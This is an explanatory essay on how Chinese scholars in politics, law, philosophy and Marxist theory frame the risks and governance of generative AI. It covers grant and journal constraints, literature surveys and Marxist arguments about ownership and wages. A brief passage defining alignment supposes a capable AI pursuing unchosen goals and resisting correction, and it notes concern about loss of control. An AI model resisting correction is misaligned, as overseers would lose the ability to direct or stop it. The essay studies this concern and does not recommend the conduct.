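# How Chinese political science, law and philosophy frame the risks and governance of generative AI

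## Who writes about AI risk in Chinese universities, and under what limits

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese scholars of politics, law, philosophy and Marxist theory have written extensively, mostly in Chinese, about the risks of generative AI and who should govern it. They work in state universities, academies and Party schools, rely heavily on state research money, and usually address their recommendations to the government. These conditions affect which risks they discuss and how.

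### Generative AI, alignment and *anquan*

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, video or code. Hebei Finance University's *学科动态专题报道* (2025), a library bulletin for researchers, defines it in much the same way and adds that such systems answer a user's request with models that developers have trained beforehand. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and then writes by the same method. Nobody writes its answers in advance. Much of the political and legal worry begins because nobody reviews those answers before they reach the user, as an editor would at a newspaper.

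Alignment (对齐, *duiqi*) means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Developers pursue it mostly through further training, in which people or other models rate the system's answers and developers adjust the system to give more of the kind that score well. The term also covers the longer-term worry that a very capable system might pursue goals nobody chose for it and resist correction. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese social scientists often speak of aligning *values*, which makes the question of whose values more prominent. The National Social Science Fund of China's *2025年国家社科基金重大项目招标选题* (2025), a list of topics for the country's largest social science grants, includes one on the "value alignment" (价值观对齐) of generative AI.

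The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, the absence of accidents, and security, the absence of threats. In a 2018 speech, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, set a goal for AI that can be translated as "ensure AI is safe, reliable, and controllable" or "ensure AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". The first translation suggests preventing malfunctions, while the second suggests preventing rivals from gaining a hold over the technology. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, kept both meanings by translating the word as "safe [or secure]" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he judged from the context that senior leaders had for years used the phrase to mean national security and sovereign control more than the technical safety of the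 systems.

Context does not always make clear whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, translated as "safety" in the official English version. Sheehan agreed with that reading because the clause appears alongside food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while the Party dealt with AI-generated content in another part of the document. Later commentaries were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, pointed to the dangers of large models themselves.

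The word paired with *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security") sometimes determines its meaning. In the fund's 2025 topics, *zhengzhi anquan* (政治安全) is political security, which in Party usage means first of all the Party's hold on power, and *neirong anquan* (内容安全) concerns what a system is allowed to generate. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated title should check which *anquan* the author meant before comparing it with anything from a Western laboratory.

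### Who writes

The scholars closest to government work in schools of politics and public administration. Jia Kai, of the School of International and Public Affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is fairly typical. According to a short University of Hong Kong biography, *Kai Jia* (2025), he has led two projects for the national fund, published more than 40 articles and helped to draft ethical governance standards. Some of these schools' work is more unusual. China Daily's *Experts debate AI, climate change and global tech wars* covered a conference held by the politics school of East China Normal University, whose dean, Wu Guanjun, also runs an Institute for Singularity Politics.

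Legal scholars study who is liable, who owns what a model produces and what a regulator may demand. Sheehan names Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law as a notable voice in the policy debate. Zhejiang University's *浙江大学2025年国家社会科学基金年度项目立项名单* (2025), a list of that year's national grants, includes projects by legal scholars on deepfakes and on whether courts can explain decisions they reach with AI.

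Philosophers, who work in university departments and at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, take on the most speculative questions. The academy's Duan Weiwen is among the best-known writers on the ethics of technology. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written for a Fudan University think tank in July 2026, examines how risks change in an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Duan was an adviser, along with scholars from Renmin University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Macau.

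Schools of Marxism, which have no close counterpart in Western universities, teach the political theory courses that all Chinese undergraduates must take and do research in Marxist theory. Some of their writing on AI concerns their own classrooms. In *生成式人工智能赋能思政课教学的现实审思*, Yang (2025), at the College of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, weighed what generative AI can do for those courses against the unreliability and ideological slant of its output. Other authors write about national policy in language close to the Party's. Li's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, published on the Marxism Research Network website, opens by quoting Xi's remarks to the Politburo.

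Party schools train officials, but their staff also do research and compete with other researchers for the same grants. In *2025年度山东省社会科学规划研究项目立项名单* (2025), Shandong province's grant list, the provincial Party school holds one of the 40 key awards, for work on sources from a revolutionary base area. The list also includes a critique of the "logic of capital" in digital labour, from Yantai University, and a study of who owns the copyright in AI-generated works, from Shandong University.

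### Grants and journals

The National Social Science Fund, set up in 1986, is the main funder of these disciplines. Peking University describes the number of projects a university wins as an important indicator of its research strength. The office that runs the fund sits under a leading group that the Party's propaganda chief headed in 2020, when Neil Thomas analysed the fund's records in MacroPolo's *More Money for Marxism in China's Social Science Research*. He counted 503 projects in 1993 and 5,463 in 2020. After Xi took office in late 2012, the shares going to Marxism and scientific socialism, ethnic studies and Party history rose fastest, while those going to economics, law, literature and philosophy fell most. This gives young scholars a reason to frame topics such as AI in Marxist terms. Party language influenced research funding before Xi, though, and Holbig (2014), a political scientist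 at Goethe University Frankfurt, was already writing about how it limited research agendas.

The fund combines ordinary peer review with political duties. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (2026) circulated the current terms to its staff in May. A key project brings 350,000 yuan and most others 200,000. Applicants devise their own topics; the fund names broad directions but no longer tells each discipline what to study. Expert reviewers then read an anonymous outline of up to 7,000 characters. The political duties weigh more once the money arrives. The project leader must check everything the team publishes under the grant for political orientation as well as academic quality, and bears first responsibility for it, so researchers do much of the control themselves before any editor or official sees a draft. Except in special cases, final results must be appraised before publication,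 and a scholar who publishes without permission forfeits the grant agreement.

State funding lists show which topics the government wants researched. The National Social Science Fund of China's *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目重点研究方向* (2026), its list of priority directions, starts with Xi Jinping Thought and basic Marxist theory and places AI governance, the ethics of technology and the effects of digital technology on jobs further down. The 2025 list for major projects is more specific. Of its 315 titles, 14 contain the words "artificial intelligence", and their subjects include the labour market, international governance, copyright, deepfakes in criminal justice and the regulation of generated content. No title mentions loss of control, but this is weak evidence of indifference, because the list covers only the largest grants and one title, on how the risks of an "intelligent society" form and spread,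 could include the subject. The list is better evidence that the state's most pressing questions in 2025 were about work, content and political security.

Provinces and cities run similar but smaller schemes. In Guangzhou, experts review the proposals, and then the propaganda department of the city's Party committee makes the final decision, according to the Guangzhou Social Science Planning Office's notice of 390 new projects, *关于广州市哲学社会科学发展“十四五”规划2025年度常规课题（共建）立项的通知* (2025).

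Journals also screen what scholars publish. When universities hire and promote in these fields, they look first for articles in journals listed in the CSSCI, an index of leading social science titles that Nanjing University compiles. CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, includes those journals and thousands of lesser ones, so surveys of the AI literature usually count articles in one or the other. Each journal also has a sponsoring institution that answers for its contents. Editors who want to protect their journal's ranking and satisfy its sponsor have little to gain from an article that might cause trouble.

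### What scholars can argue

The limits on public discussion vary by subject. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that they were extremely strict on Taiwan and that the range of politically sensitive subjects had kept growing under Xi, but that debate on AI rules was "unusually lively and open". He suggested this was because the subject was technical and new, and ministries had not yet spent decades defending positions on it.

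Two episodes support his view. Academics and journalists documented how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous work, and the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms included protections for such workers. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no language model could meet. Scholars and companies debated the draft in public, and the final version was much less restrictive. Companies were also lobbying, so the changes cannot be credited to scholars alone. But scholars were able to publish criticism of a draft from a powerful Party regulator.

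In its 2021 report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, MERICS, a Berlin institute for China studies, found that Chinese AI ethics research dealt mostly with concepts and proposed frameworks. It found few critical studies of specific applications, at a time when the state was using AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. MERICS also warned against treating all this scholarship as state-driven, since many researchers plainly cared about the questions for their own sake. Both observations fit the incentives scholars face. Criticising a platform company, an American laboratory or a badly drafted clause is much easier than criticising the police or the Party's own use of AI, so this literature probably overstates the share of danger that comes from companies and foreigners.

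Chinese scholars do publish disagreement with the leadership, usually indirectly. At a panel in Washington held by the Center for Strategic Translation, the historian David Ownby, who translates Chinese intellectuals, described an article by Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University. On 2 July 2021, the day after the Party's centenary celebrations, Yao argued that China should adapt Marxism through Confucianism. The Party had been talking for weeks about adapting Marxism to China without mentioning Confucius. Yao never mentioned Xi. Ownby saw the article as some sort of resistance, but said he did not quite know what to call it.

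Much of the writing closest to government follows a set form. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a pair of commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers from April 2024, examines four translated documents by officials, a state institute and academics. Rogier Creemers, of Leiden University, found that they share a pattern in which the author studies the features of the new technology, weighs its benefits against its risks, and ends by advising regulators on how to guide its spread. The same pattern is common in articles on ChatGPT in Chinese politics journals. Writers who must end with advice to the authorities have difficulty asking whether the authorities are the problem.

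### Scholars as advisers

Many of the people giving this advice also sit on the bodies that receive it. The clearest case is Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. His biography on the college's site, *薛澜*, lists him as a counsellor to the State Council (China's cabinet), chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, and joint convener of the State Council panel that appraises public administration as a discipline. These roles give him a say over both the policy and the academic field. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist now at Fudan, belongs to the same expert committee, according to an author biography from the Dutch bookseller Donner. He also led a major project for the national fund on the political safeguards for a "digital China", according to Fudan University's *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025).

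The government leans on academics partly because it lacks expertise of its own. When officials from the internet regulator first met companies to go through their algorithm filings, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, so the companies resorted to metaphors. The regulator often borrows experts from think tanks under other ministries to help write its drafts. Chinese business leaders are also less eager or less able than American ones to steer public debate, as Sheehan noted in 2024, so academics tend to fill the advisory seats. *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's CSET, lists 27 members of a separate committee that advises on AI strategy, five of them from industry.

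Sheehan's model of how AI rules come about has four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, companies and journalists argue, and the bureaucracy that writes the rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers. He could often trace specific provisions to the work of think tanks and academics, and Xi did not appear to have managed AI rules in detail. So an article by a well-placed scholar can be an early sign of a coming rule, or at least of the options being considered.

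Academic writing cannot show what the leadership has decided. Nadège Rolland, who studies China's strategic thinking at the National Bureau of Asian Research and spoke on the same Washington panel as Ownby, reads 50 or 100 papers on a question and looks for recurring themes and terms, rather than asking whether Xi listens to a given author. Jude Blanchette, another panellist, warned readers who depend on translations that some people choose texts to translate that support the story they already tell about China.

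Venue matters as much as the author's rank. In a late July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), Xue called loss of control the most concerning of the three main kinds of AI risk and said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He also praised Xi's vision and foresight at some length. In a conference speech published the same month and included in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he argued against the idea that technology determines everything, using the history of the car as his main example, and did not mention Xi.

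Xue's expert committee wrote in its 2021 ethical norms that AI must always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023. Xue made the point again in a 2026 interview in the Party's newspaper. He may have been pressing the leadership to take it more seriously, or he may have been repeating what was by then the official line, and nothing in the interview shows which.

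## What surveys of Chinese journals have counted

Chinese journals have published more on AI risk than anyone can read, so general statements about what Chinese scholars fear rest on samples. Two researchers at Finnish universities have analysed large samples. Both searched for articles on the *ethics* of AI, and that search term affects much of what they found.

### The literature before ChatGPT

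*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu 2022) counts the topics Chinese scholars wrote about before ChatGPT. Zhu, of the University of Turku, searched CNKI for articles on "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) published in CSSCI journals from 2011 to 2020, discarded the irrelevant ones and read the remaining 262 line by line. Zhu coded the concerns each author raised, the scandals and guidelines they cited, the remedies they proposed, and their gender and institution. One article could receive several codes of the same type. Of the 328 search hits, 289 came from 2020, so the results mostly reflect that year.

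| Concern | Count | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Misuse of personal data, surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Price discrimination by platforms, unequal access to AI, monopoly |
| Human agency | 88 | Whether AI could be a moral agent, or outgrow people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Who answers for a crash or a false news report |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, war, hostile propaganda |
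| Freedom | 49 | Filter bubbles, uniform judgements by machines |
| Autonomy | 42 | Dependence on AI in daily life |
| Unemployment | 41 | Job losses |
| Legality | 39 | AI's status in criminal and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms that nobody can inspect |

Unemployment came eighth in this count. The search probably missed much of the work on jobs, because economists writing about automation have little reason to use the word "ethics". Surveys of policy advisers with direct questions about jobs are separate evidence, but this count does not support the claim that unemployment is the typical Chinese worry.

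The count also does not support calling monopoly the typical worry, because Zhu coded it under equality and gave no separate figure. That category included the digital divide and the practice of charging customers different prices according to their profiles, which Chinese authors call "big data backstabbing" (大数据杀熟). Another coder might have classified monopoly differently. *生成式人工智能的科技安全风险与防范*, by Sun and Bao (2024) of Xi'an Jiaotong University's law school, lists the monopoly of technological resources as a national security risk, next to "digital hegemony".

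Nearly half of the security codes concerned national security risks, such as an AI arms race or deepfakes used by terrorists and hostile foreign powers. There were roughly two dozen such mentions in 262 articles, fewer than a reader of official Chinese documents might expect. Authors seldom used the word "freedom" (自由), even when describing its loss, and they discussed surveillance as a privacy issue.

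Only 120 articles cited a real case, and most of the examples were foreign. Google appeared 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, while ByteDance, the most mentioned Chinese company, appeared 8 times. The most mentioned single case, with 28 mentions, was AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program. Authors rarely discussed the government's own uses of AI, such as facial recognition for surveillance. MERICS had observed the same gap a year earlier. Zhu suggested that scholars might be avoiding controversy or that journals might be filtering out criticism of domestic cases, but could not say which.

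In 166 of the articles the author proposed remedies, usually two or three. The most common was what Zhu calls structural reform (73), which covers ethics committees, audits of algorithms, penalties and subsidies. New legislation followed (69), then a clearer definition of values (64) and ethical principles (52). Zhu inferred that Chinese scholars prefer binding government legislation to weak principles issued by institutions. The gap between 69 and 52 is weak evidence for this, though the support for audits and penalties also suggests it. International cooperation came last (23), although Zhu notes that China helped draft UNESCO's AI recommendation. More articles cited the EU's data protection law (43) and its guidelines for trustworthy AI (40) than the Chinese government's own principles (21), and 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

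Zhu concluded that men and elite universities in the east dominated the Chinese discussion of AI ethics. Men were 63% of first authors, and institutions in eastern China produced 63% of the articles. Tsinghua produced the most, with 15. But the five most productive universities accounted for only about a fifth of the sample, and the authors came from 198 institutions. Only seven articles had an author with a background in the hard sciences, so people who build AI systems were almost absent from the discussion.

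Zhu acknowledged that the search term left gaps, because scholars who share these concerns may write about "governance" (治理) instead of ethics. The same search also returned more articles over time, from 328 in March 2021 to 332 that July and many more in January 2022, partly because journals upload some articles to CNKI late.

### A comparison with Europe

*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, extended the count to 2024 and compared Chinese work with European work. Jiang used 844 Chinese articles from CNKI and 598 English articles by authors at EU institutions from Web of Science, a citation database. The searches returned 2,339 Chinese articles, and to keep them from greatly outnumbering the European ones, Jiang took only the top 30% of the larger yearly groups by CNKI's relevance ranking. The sample also includes science journals,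 which supplied 139 of the Chinese articles.

Jiang gave every article to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a list of 29 topics, and asked it to answer yes or no on whether the article discussed each one. A topic's density is the share of articles that got a yes.

Privacy and human autonomy ranked high in both China and Europe. Chinese authors wrote more about security and uncontrollability, meaning AI that behaves in ways people cannot predict or control, while Europeans wrote more about transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Authors in both regions most often proposed ethical standards and responsible use, but Chinese authors put more weight on legislation, and Europeans on human oversight and building ethics into products. This partly conflicts with the earlier count, in which Chinese authors proposed legislation more often than ethical principles.

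Jiang found that Chinese authors wrote more about transparency, privacy and fairness in 2020–2024 than in 2015–2019, and proposed technical solutions much more often. Social scientists accounted for much of the increase in technical proposals. Chinese scientists wrote more about severe harms, which include physical injury and autonomous weapons, and called for international cooperation more than Chinese social scientists did. In Europe, interest in unemployment and uncontrollability declined.

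These results need considerable caution. To check the model, Jiang labelled 78 of the papers by hand, at most ten from each combination of region, field and period. Jiang measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the model finds most of the papers that discuss a topic and is usually right when it identifies one. Of the scores for single topics within these groups, 72.8% passed Jiang's threshold of 0.65. But Jiang lists Chinese social science from 2020 to 2024 as the weakest group, with an average of 0.38. That group contains 568 of the 844 Chinese articles and is where most of any reaction to ChatGPT would appear. The model often marked topics as present when they were not, and Jiang dropped three topics, including environmental harm, because it performed so badly on them.

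Jiang then adjusted the model's answers, but the method could not correct much. For each topic in each group, Jiang calculated the share of hand-labelled papers on which the model had been right, multiplied every yes (counted as 1) by that share, and kept the yes if the result was at least 0.5. If the model was right on five papers out of ten, every yes for that topic in that group would remain, including the wrong ones. If it was right on four, every yes would become a no, and the topic would disappear from the group. The method left every no unchanged, so it could not correct the wrong ones.

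Language may also have exaggerated the Chinese lead on security. The model received the topic names without definitions. The English list had "Security", and the Chinese list had 安全性, a form of the broader word *anquan*. The model could therefore have counted a Chinese article about system failures under security but not a similar English article about "safety".

The evidence for change over time is weaker still for Europe, since the earlier period contains only 23 European papers. ChatGPT was also released midway through the later period, so Jiang's figures cannot separate its effect from other developments after 2020. Jiang explained the regional differences mainly through culture, contrasting Confucian concern for stability and trust in government with European liberalism and suspicion of power, but the counts do not test this explanation. Chinese authors used the term "human rights" less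 than their interest in privacy and fairness would suggest. Jiang pointed to political sensitivity as the reason, which is a more direct explanation than Confucian culture.

The two researchers used different methods, but both found that Chinese scholars of AI ethics write a great deal about privacy and human agency and take law seriously as a remedy. These findings therefore deserve the most confidence.

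### Counts limited to generative AI

Several Chinese studies have counted work on generative AI itself. Wuhan University Library (June 2024) compared papers on AI-generated content in CNKI and Web of Science, and reported that Chinese authors paid considerable attention to legal and moral risks as well as the technology's uses. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025) maps the keywords of 486 articles from core journals and groups the research into studies of the technology, its applications and the governance of its risks. The most common topics include data security, higher education and "agile governance", in which regulators revise rules as a technology changes.

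Education is even more prominent in *基于BERTopic的生成式人工智能主题图谱与演化分析* (2025), which used software to group texts by similarity of meaning. It identified 20 themes, among which education long remained central while interest in risk governance rose steadily. Much of the Chinese literature on generative AI is therefore about teaching.

Other reviews cover single fields. Ma and Lian (2024), in *Research Landscape of ChatGPT in the Field of Information Resources Management*, reviewed 219 Chinese papers from the discipline that includes library and archive studies. Those papers touched on law and national security as well as library services. Ma and Lian found too few worked examples in them and called for empirical research to test the claimed effects. *人工智能与公共治理*, which covers ten years of Chinese and foreign articles on AI and public governance, also recommends more empirical work. It divides the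 field into research on AI as a tool of government and research on how to govern AI.

These studies map keywords and themes. None counts articles by the danger each author fears, so none offers a ranking like Zhu's for the years since ChatGPT.

### An ordinary article

He Wei (2024), of the School of Philosophy and Public Administration at Henan University, published *生成式人工智能技术的伦理风险及负责任创新治理研究* in August. The paper is about the ethical risks of generative AI and its governance through responsible innovation. He Wei acknowledges a national fund grant for a project on modernising grassroots governance. Neither the paper's subject nor its argument is unusual, so it is a useful example.

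It begins with the features of the technology. He Wei explains in four steps how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, then lists the breakthroughs it represents, including a shift from user-written to AI-written content. The predicted benefits come next: generative AI will raise productivity, change the relations of production (a Marxist term for how people are organised and relate to one another at work) and help industries upgrade.

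The article then uses the phrase "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) to introduce four risks. On privacy, He Wei warns that a model can combine scattered harmless facts until a person becomes "transparent". On bias, the evidence includes two items He Wei took from Chinese news outlets. One is a finding that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave a 70.95% probability that a teacher was male, and the other is a UNESCO report that language models linked women with housework four times as often as men. The third risk is academic plagiarism, and the fourth is the dissolution of human subjectivity (主体性), a person's standing as one who thinks, judges and acts for themselves. People who rely on AI may hand their judgement over to it and lose their freedom as a result.

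The article goes further on freedom than most of those in Zhu's sample. He Wei names two threats, technology companies and public power (公权力). When officials use opaque algorithms to make decisions, citizens lose their rights to know, to take part and to supervise. But the specific cases are all foreign, including Italy's ban on ChatGPT and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and the article names no Chinese company or model.

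The remedies come from responsible innovation, which European scholars developed for fields such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Under this approach, innovators anticipate risks, reflect on their own assumptions, deliberate with the public and change course in response to feedback. He Wei objects that most governments' statements on responsible AI are hard to put into practice, but the four remedies have the same weakness. He Wei repeats the list of risks almost word for word under reflection and again under deliberation, without matching any remedy to any risk. Nor does He Wei explain who would convene the public debate or what would happen if it went against a developer. In the remedies, He Wei no longer treats public power as a threat. Officials are to reflect on the shortcomings of their own measures, and regulators are to track the technology as it develops.

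Creemers described this pattern among experts close to the state, but it extends well beyond them. Sun and Bao's article from Xi'an moves from four groups of risks to measures for the state, the industry, companies and users. *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* (Guo, June 2026) follows much the same order, from the origins of content risks to their types and then to proposals for law, graded regulation, algorithm audits and better-informed users.

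Articles that list several risks make the counts harder to interpret. Two paragraphs on plagiarism in a list of four risks add as much to the total as a whole article on plagiarism. Zhu's sample of 262 articles produced 745 codes for concerns, an average of nearly three per article, and the totals don't show which concern mattered most to each author.

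## The Marxist view: ownership, monopoly, work and alienation

Most writers in the journals treat the dangers of generative AI separately, but Marxist theorists trace unemployment, monopoly and the loss of independent thought to one cause, private capital's ownership of the technology. If they are right, the same model could impoverish workers in one country and free them in another, depending on who owns it. China has both large state firms and powerful private technology companies, so its experience is a fair test of the claim.

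### Value, surplus value and machines

The argument starts from Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that a commodity's value is the labour time that producers need on average to make it with the technology of the day. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister and a senior research fellow at Fudan University, explains in Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (2026) that, on this theory, only people create value. A machine, however useful, just passes on the value of the labour that went into building it.

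Surplus value is the difference between the value workers produce and what they earn. An employee who works eight hours a day might create enough value in five of them to cover the wage. Marx called those five hours necessary labour time. The other three are surplus labour time, and the employer keeps what the worker produces in them. The rate of surplus value is the ratio of surplus to necessary labour time, here 3 to 5, or 60%. Employers can raise it by lengthening the working day, or by producing food, clothing and housing so cheaply that fewer hours cover a worker's living costs.

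Machines help with this second method. A firm that installs better machines before its rivals makes its goods with less labour and still sells them at the old price, so it earns extra surplus value. Its rivals then copy it, prices fall and the advantage disappears, but every firm now employs fewer people for the same output.

Marx also separated the forces of production (the tools, skills and knowledge a society uses to produce things) from the relations of production (who owns those things, who directs the work and who gets what). He argued that machinery is no more an economic category than an ox pulling a plough, but that the factory is one because it is a way of organising people. This distinction lets Chinese Marxists welcome AI as a force of production while condemning how capitalists use it, which is convenient because their government wants AI in every industry.

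AI poses a problem for Marx's labour theory of value, because a model that can do a translator's job might seem to create value too. Yu Tianyu (2025), of Jilin University's School of Marxism, responds in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* by distinguishing concrete labour from abstract labour. Concrete labour is a particular activity, such as translating, while abstract labour is human effort in general, and only abstract labour forms value. Yu argues that AI can take over some concrete labour, but that it is itself a product of human labour and cannot replace abstract labour. Cheng Meng (2026), of Wuhan University, argues similarly in *劳动力商品化与智能时代的“知识价值论”批判* that knowledge makes work more productive without becoming a source of value, and that knowledge workers sell their labour power to capital like other workers.

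Under this defence, nothing AI does could count against the theory, because Yu and Cheng can classify anything it learns to do as concrete labour. But the wage forecasts do not depend on the theory, only on the premise that the owner of whatever replaces workers collects the income those workers used to earn.

### How income moves to the owners of computing power

In *马克思机器体系理论视域下人工智能技术资本主义应用困境研究*, Xu Jingyi (2025), also at Jilin's School of Marxism, groups AI's effects under capitalism by the roles Marx gave machinery. As a means of labour, AI deepens the exploitation of gig workers. As fixed capital (equipment that firms must keep renewing), it causes waves of unemployment and draws investment from production into speculation. As the technical basis of the whole economy, it widens the wealth gap.

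Yang Tianyu's *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, published by the Marxism Research Network in 2026, gives the fullest account of the mechanisms. In one of Yang's examples, factory operators wear watches whose sensors record their movements, and software adjusts their workload to fill idle minutes. Platforms also cut jobs into small tasks and send them to whoever is available, which leaves workers without a steady employer or colleagues to organise with. Firms in rich countries buy data labelling, the sorting and tagging of training material, from poorer countries, where Yang cites pay of 30 cents for four hours. Companies that control platforms, algorithms and data can keep their profits above the average that competition would otherwise impose.

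For example, a hypothetical translation firm has sales of 20 million yuan a year. It pays 100 translators 100,000 yuan each, spends 4 million on rent and other costs, and makes a profit of 6 million. It then licenses a language model for 5 million a year, dismisses 60 translators and translates as much as before. Later its rivals do the same, and competition pushes prices down by a quarter.

| Million yuan a year | Before AI | After the firm adopts AI | After its rivals adopt AI |
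|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Wages | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Fee to the model's owner | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Other costs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Firm's profit | 6 | 7 | 2 |

When the firm adopts AI, its translators' wages fall by 6 million yuan, from half of sales to a fifth. The model's owner gets 5 million of that and the firm gets 1 million. Once the rivals catch up, customers gain 5 million from lower prices and the firm earns less than it did at the start. The model's owner still collects its fee as long as it has few competitors of its own, which is why monopoly matters so much to the Marxist argument.

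Suppose that chips and electricity account for 2 million of the fee, which leaves the model's owner a profit of 3 million. If the state owned that company and gave the profit to the 60 dismissed translators, each would receive 50,000 yuan, only half the old wage. A private owner has no reason to do this, and a state owner would still have to decide to do it. Strong competition among model suppliers would push the fee down towards 2 million, so the gain would go to their customers instead.

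### Yang's case for public ownership

Yang accepts Western economists' account of AI and inequality, in which income moves from wages to profits, the gap between skilled and unskilled workers widens, and new jobs appear in different sectors from the ones that shrink. But Yang objects that these economists treat the technology as the cause and ignore who owns it. In Yang's view, the usual remedies all fail under capitalism because they reduce the rate of surplus value.

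Social insurance relies on contributions from a long-term employer, which gig workers don't have. Cutting the working week from 80 hours to 60 and then to 40 worked in the past, but workers won those cuts through strong unions, which AI weakens. Yang cites a French proposal to cut the week from 39 hours to 33 and pay by only 5%, which would have made each hour of labour about 12% more expensive. France never adopted it. Basic income, a regular payment to everyone, requires higher taxes. Firms then adopt more AI to restore their profits, more people lose their jobs, and taxes have to rise again.

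Yang argues that under socialism the state can pay a basic income out of the profits of the firms it owns, with only a limited rise in taxes. Yang adds that the Party can order all firms to shorten the working day, and that state capital can fund citizens' creative projects and leave them a share of the returns. Yang calls basic income "capital returns" in a socialist country and "social welfare" in a capitalist one, since under socialism the people are paid as owners. Xi Jinping has attacked generous welfare states, so the wording may also make the proposal easier to publish.

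The argument is weakest on funding. Yang reports that nearly half of spending from the state capital budget already goes to social security and public livelihood, but doesn't estimate how much state firms would have to earn to support 1.4 billion people. The claim about taxes also depends on the kind of tax. Firms might well automate more if the government taxed all profits, but a tax on the use of AI would make automation less attractive.

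Other authors expect the technology itself to favour socialism. Chen Mingsheng (2024), of the business school at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *人工智能发展、生产方式变化与全体人民共同富裕的实现* that automation links production together on a larger scale, which gives public firms a competitive edge and gradually raises their share of the economy. Chen argues that basic income then becomes necessary, justified and affordable. Varoufakis found a similar hope among Chinese Marxists. They believe that as the labour needed to make goods shrinks towards zero, goods become so cheap that they have almost no exchange value. Capitalism cannot survive this because it needs surplus value, but a state that does not depend on profit can automate production completely. Feng Xiang, a legal scholar at Tsinghua, has argued that AI could make economic planning work.

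Fewer economists hold these views than the volume of Marxist writing suggests. About two years before the column, a professor in one of China's top economics departments told Varoufakis that most colleagues endorsed Marxism only in words.

### The same fears from ordinary economics

Standard economic models can lead to many of the same worries as Marxist theory. In *超越 ChatGPT* (2023), Chen Yongwei, who heads research at the Beijing journal *Comparative Studies*, used such models to forecast monopoly, white-collar unemployment and rising returns to capital.

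Chen Yongwei analysed monopoly starting from a theory that markets stay efficient as long as newcomers can enter them. No law kept firms out of generative AI, and the main training methods were public. Yet few firms could afford to train a large model, so cost alone protected the largest firms. Regulators had begun to watch for "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant company buys a promising rival, but the largest firms had found a way around this scrutiny. Microsoft worked with OpenAI through a partnership that gave it no controlling stake, which is harder for a regulator to challenge.

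Earlier research held that automation replaces routine work, which people with little education mostly do. Chen Yongwei thought ChatGPT did not fit this pattern. He cites a study estimating that ChatGPT would fully affect 95 of 126 professional occupations and none of 51 elementary ones.

Marxists and ordinary economists disagree more about what to do. Chen Yongwei would tax companies that use AI heavily, reduce the tax for those that keep people on, and use the money to support workers who cannot find new jobs. If AI creates enough wealth, the tax might one day pay for a basic income. A tax of this kind avoids Yang's spiral. But Chen Yongwei also wants the government to promote gig work, because jobs will change more often and take fewer hours. Yang sees gig work as employers' way of escaping their obligations. Yang also wants public ownership, while Chen Yongwei thinks existing competition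 law, with some new guidelines, is enough for now.

### Monopoly over knowledge

Wu Jing (2023), a philosopher at Nanjing Normal University, worries about a kind of monopoly that competition law barely addresses. In *通用人工智能會預設一種“公理化”的普遍性嗎?*, Wu asks whether general-purpose AI sets a single standard for what counts as knowledge. Wu takes the term "axiomatic" from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They argue that particular codes and customs governed people's lives in older societies, and that capitalism replaces these with a few general rules that apply everywhere without any explanation of their meaning. In their account, capitalism can absorb almost anything it can quantify.

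Wu sees the same pattern in language models. Developers turn everything people have written into statistical relations in a single model, which makes very different experiences comparable. Knowledge that was once spread across many places and traditions now comes from one centre. People also trust the model too much because it talks fluently. Wu cites research from Georgia Tech in which people with and without technical training blindly trusted a system's output because it came as numbers.

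Generated text then fills the internet and ends up in the training data for the next model. Researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere found that models trained on such text "collapse", meaning that each generation produces a narrower range of answers and unusual cases disappear. Wu considers the result open in form, because anyone can ask anything, but closed in content.

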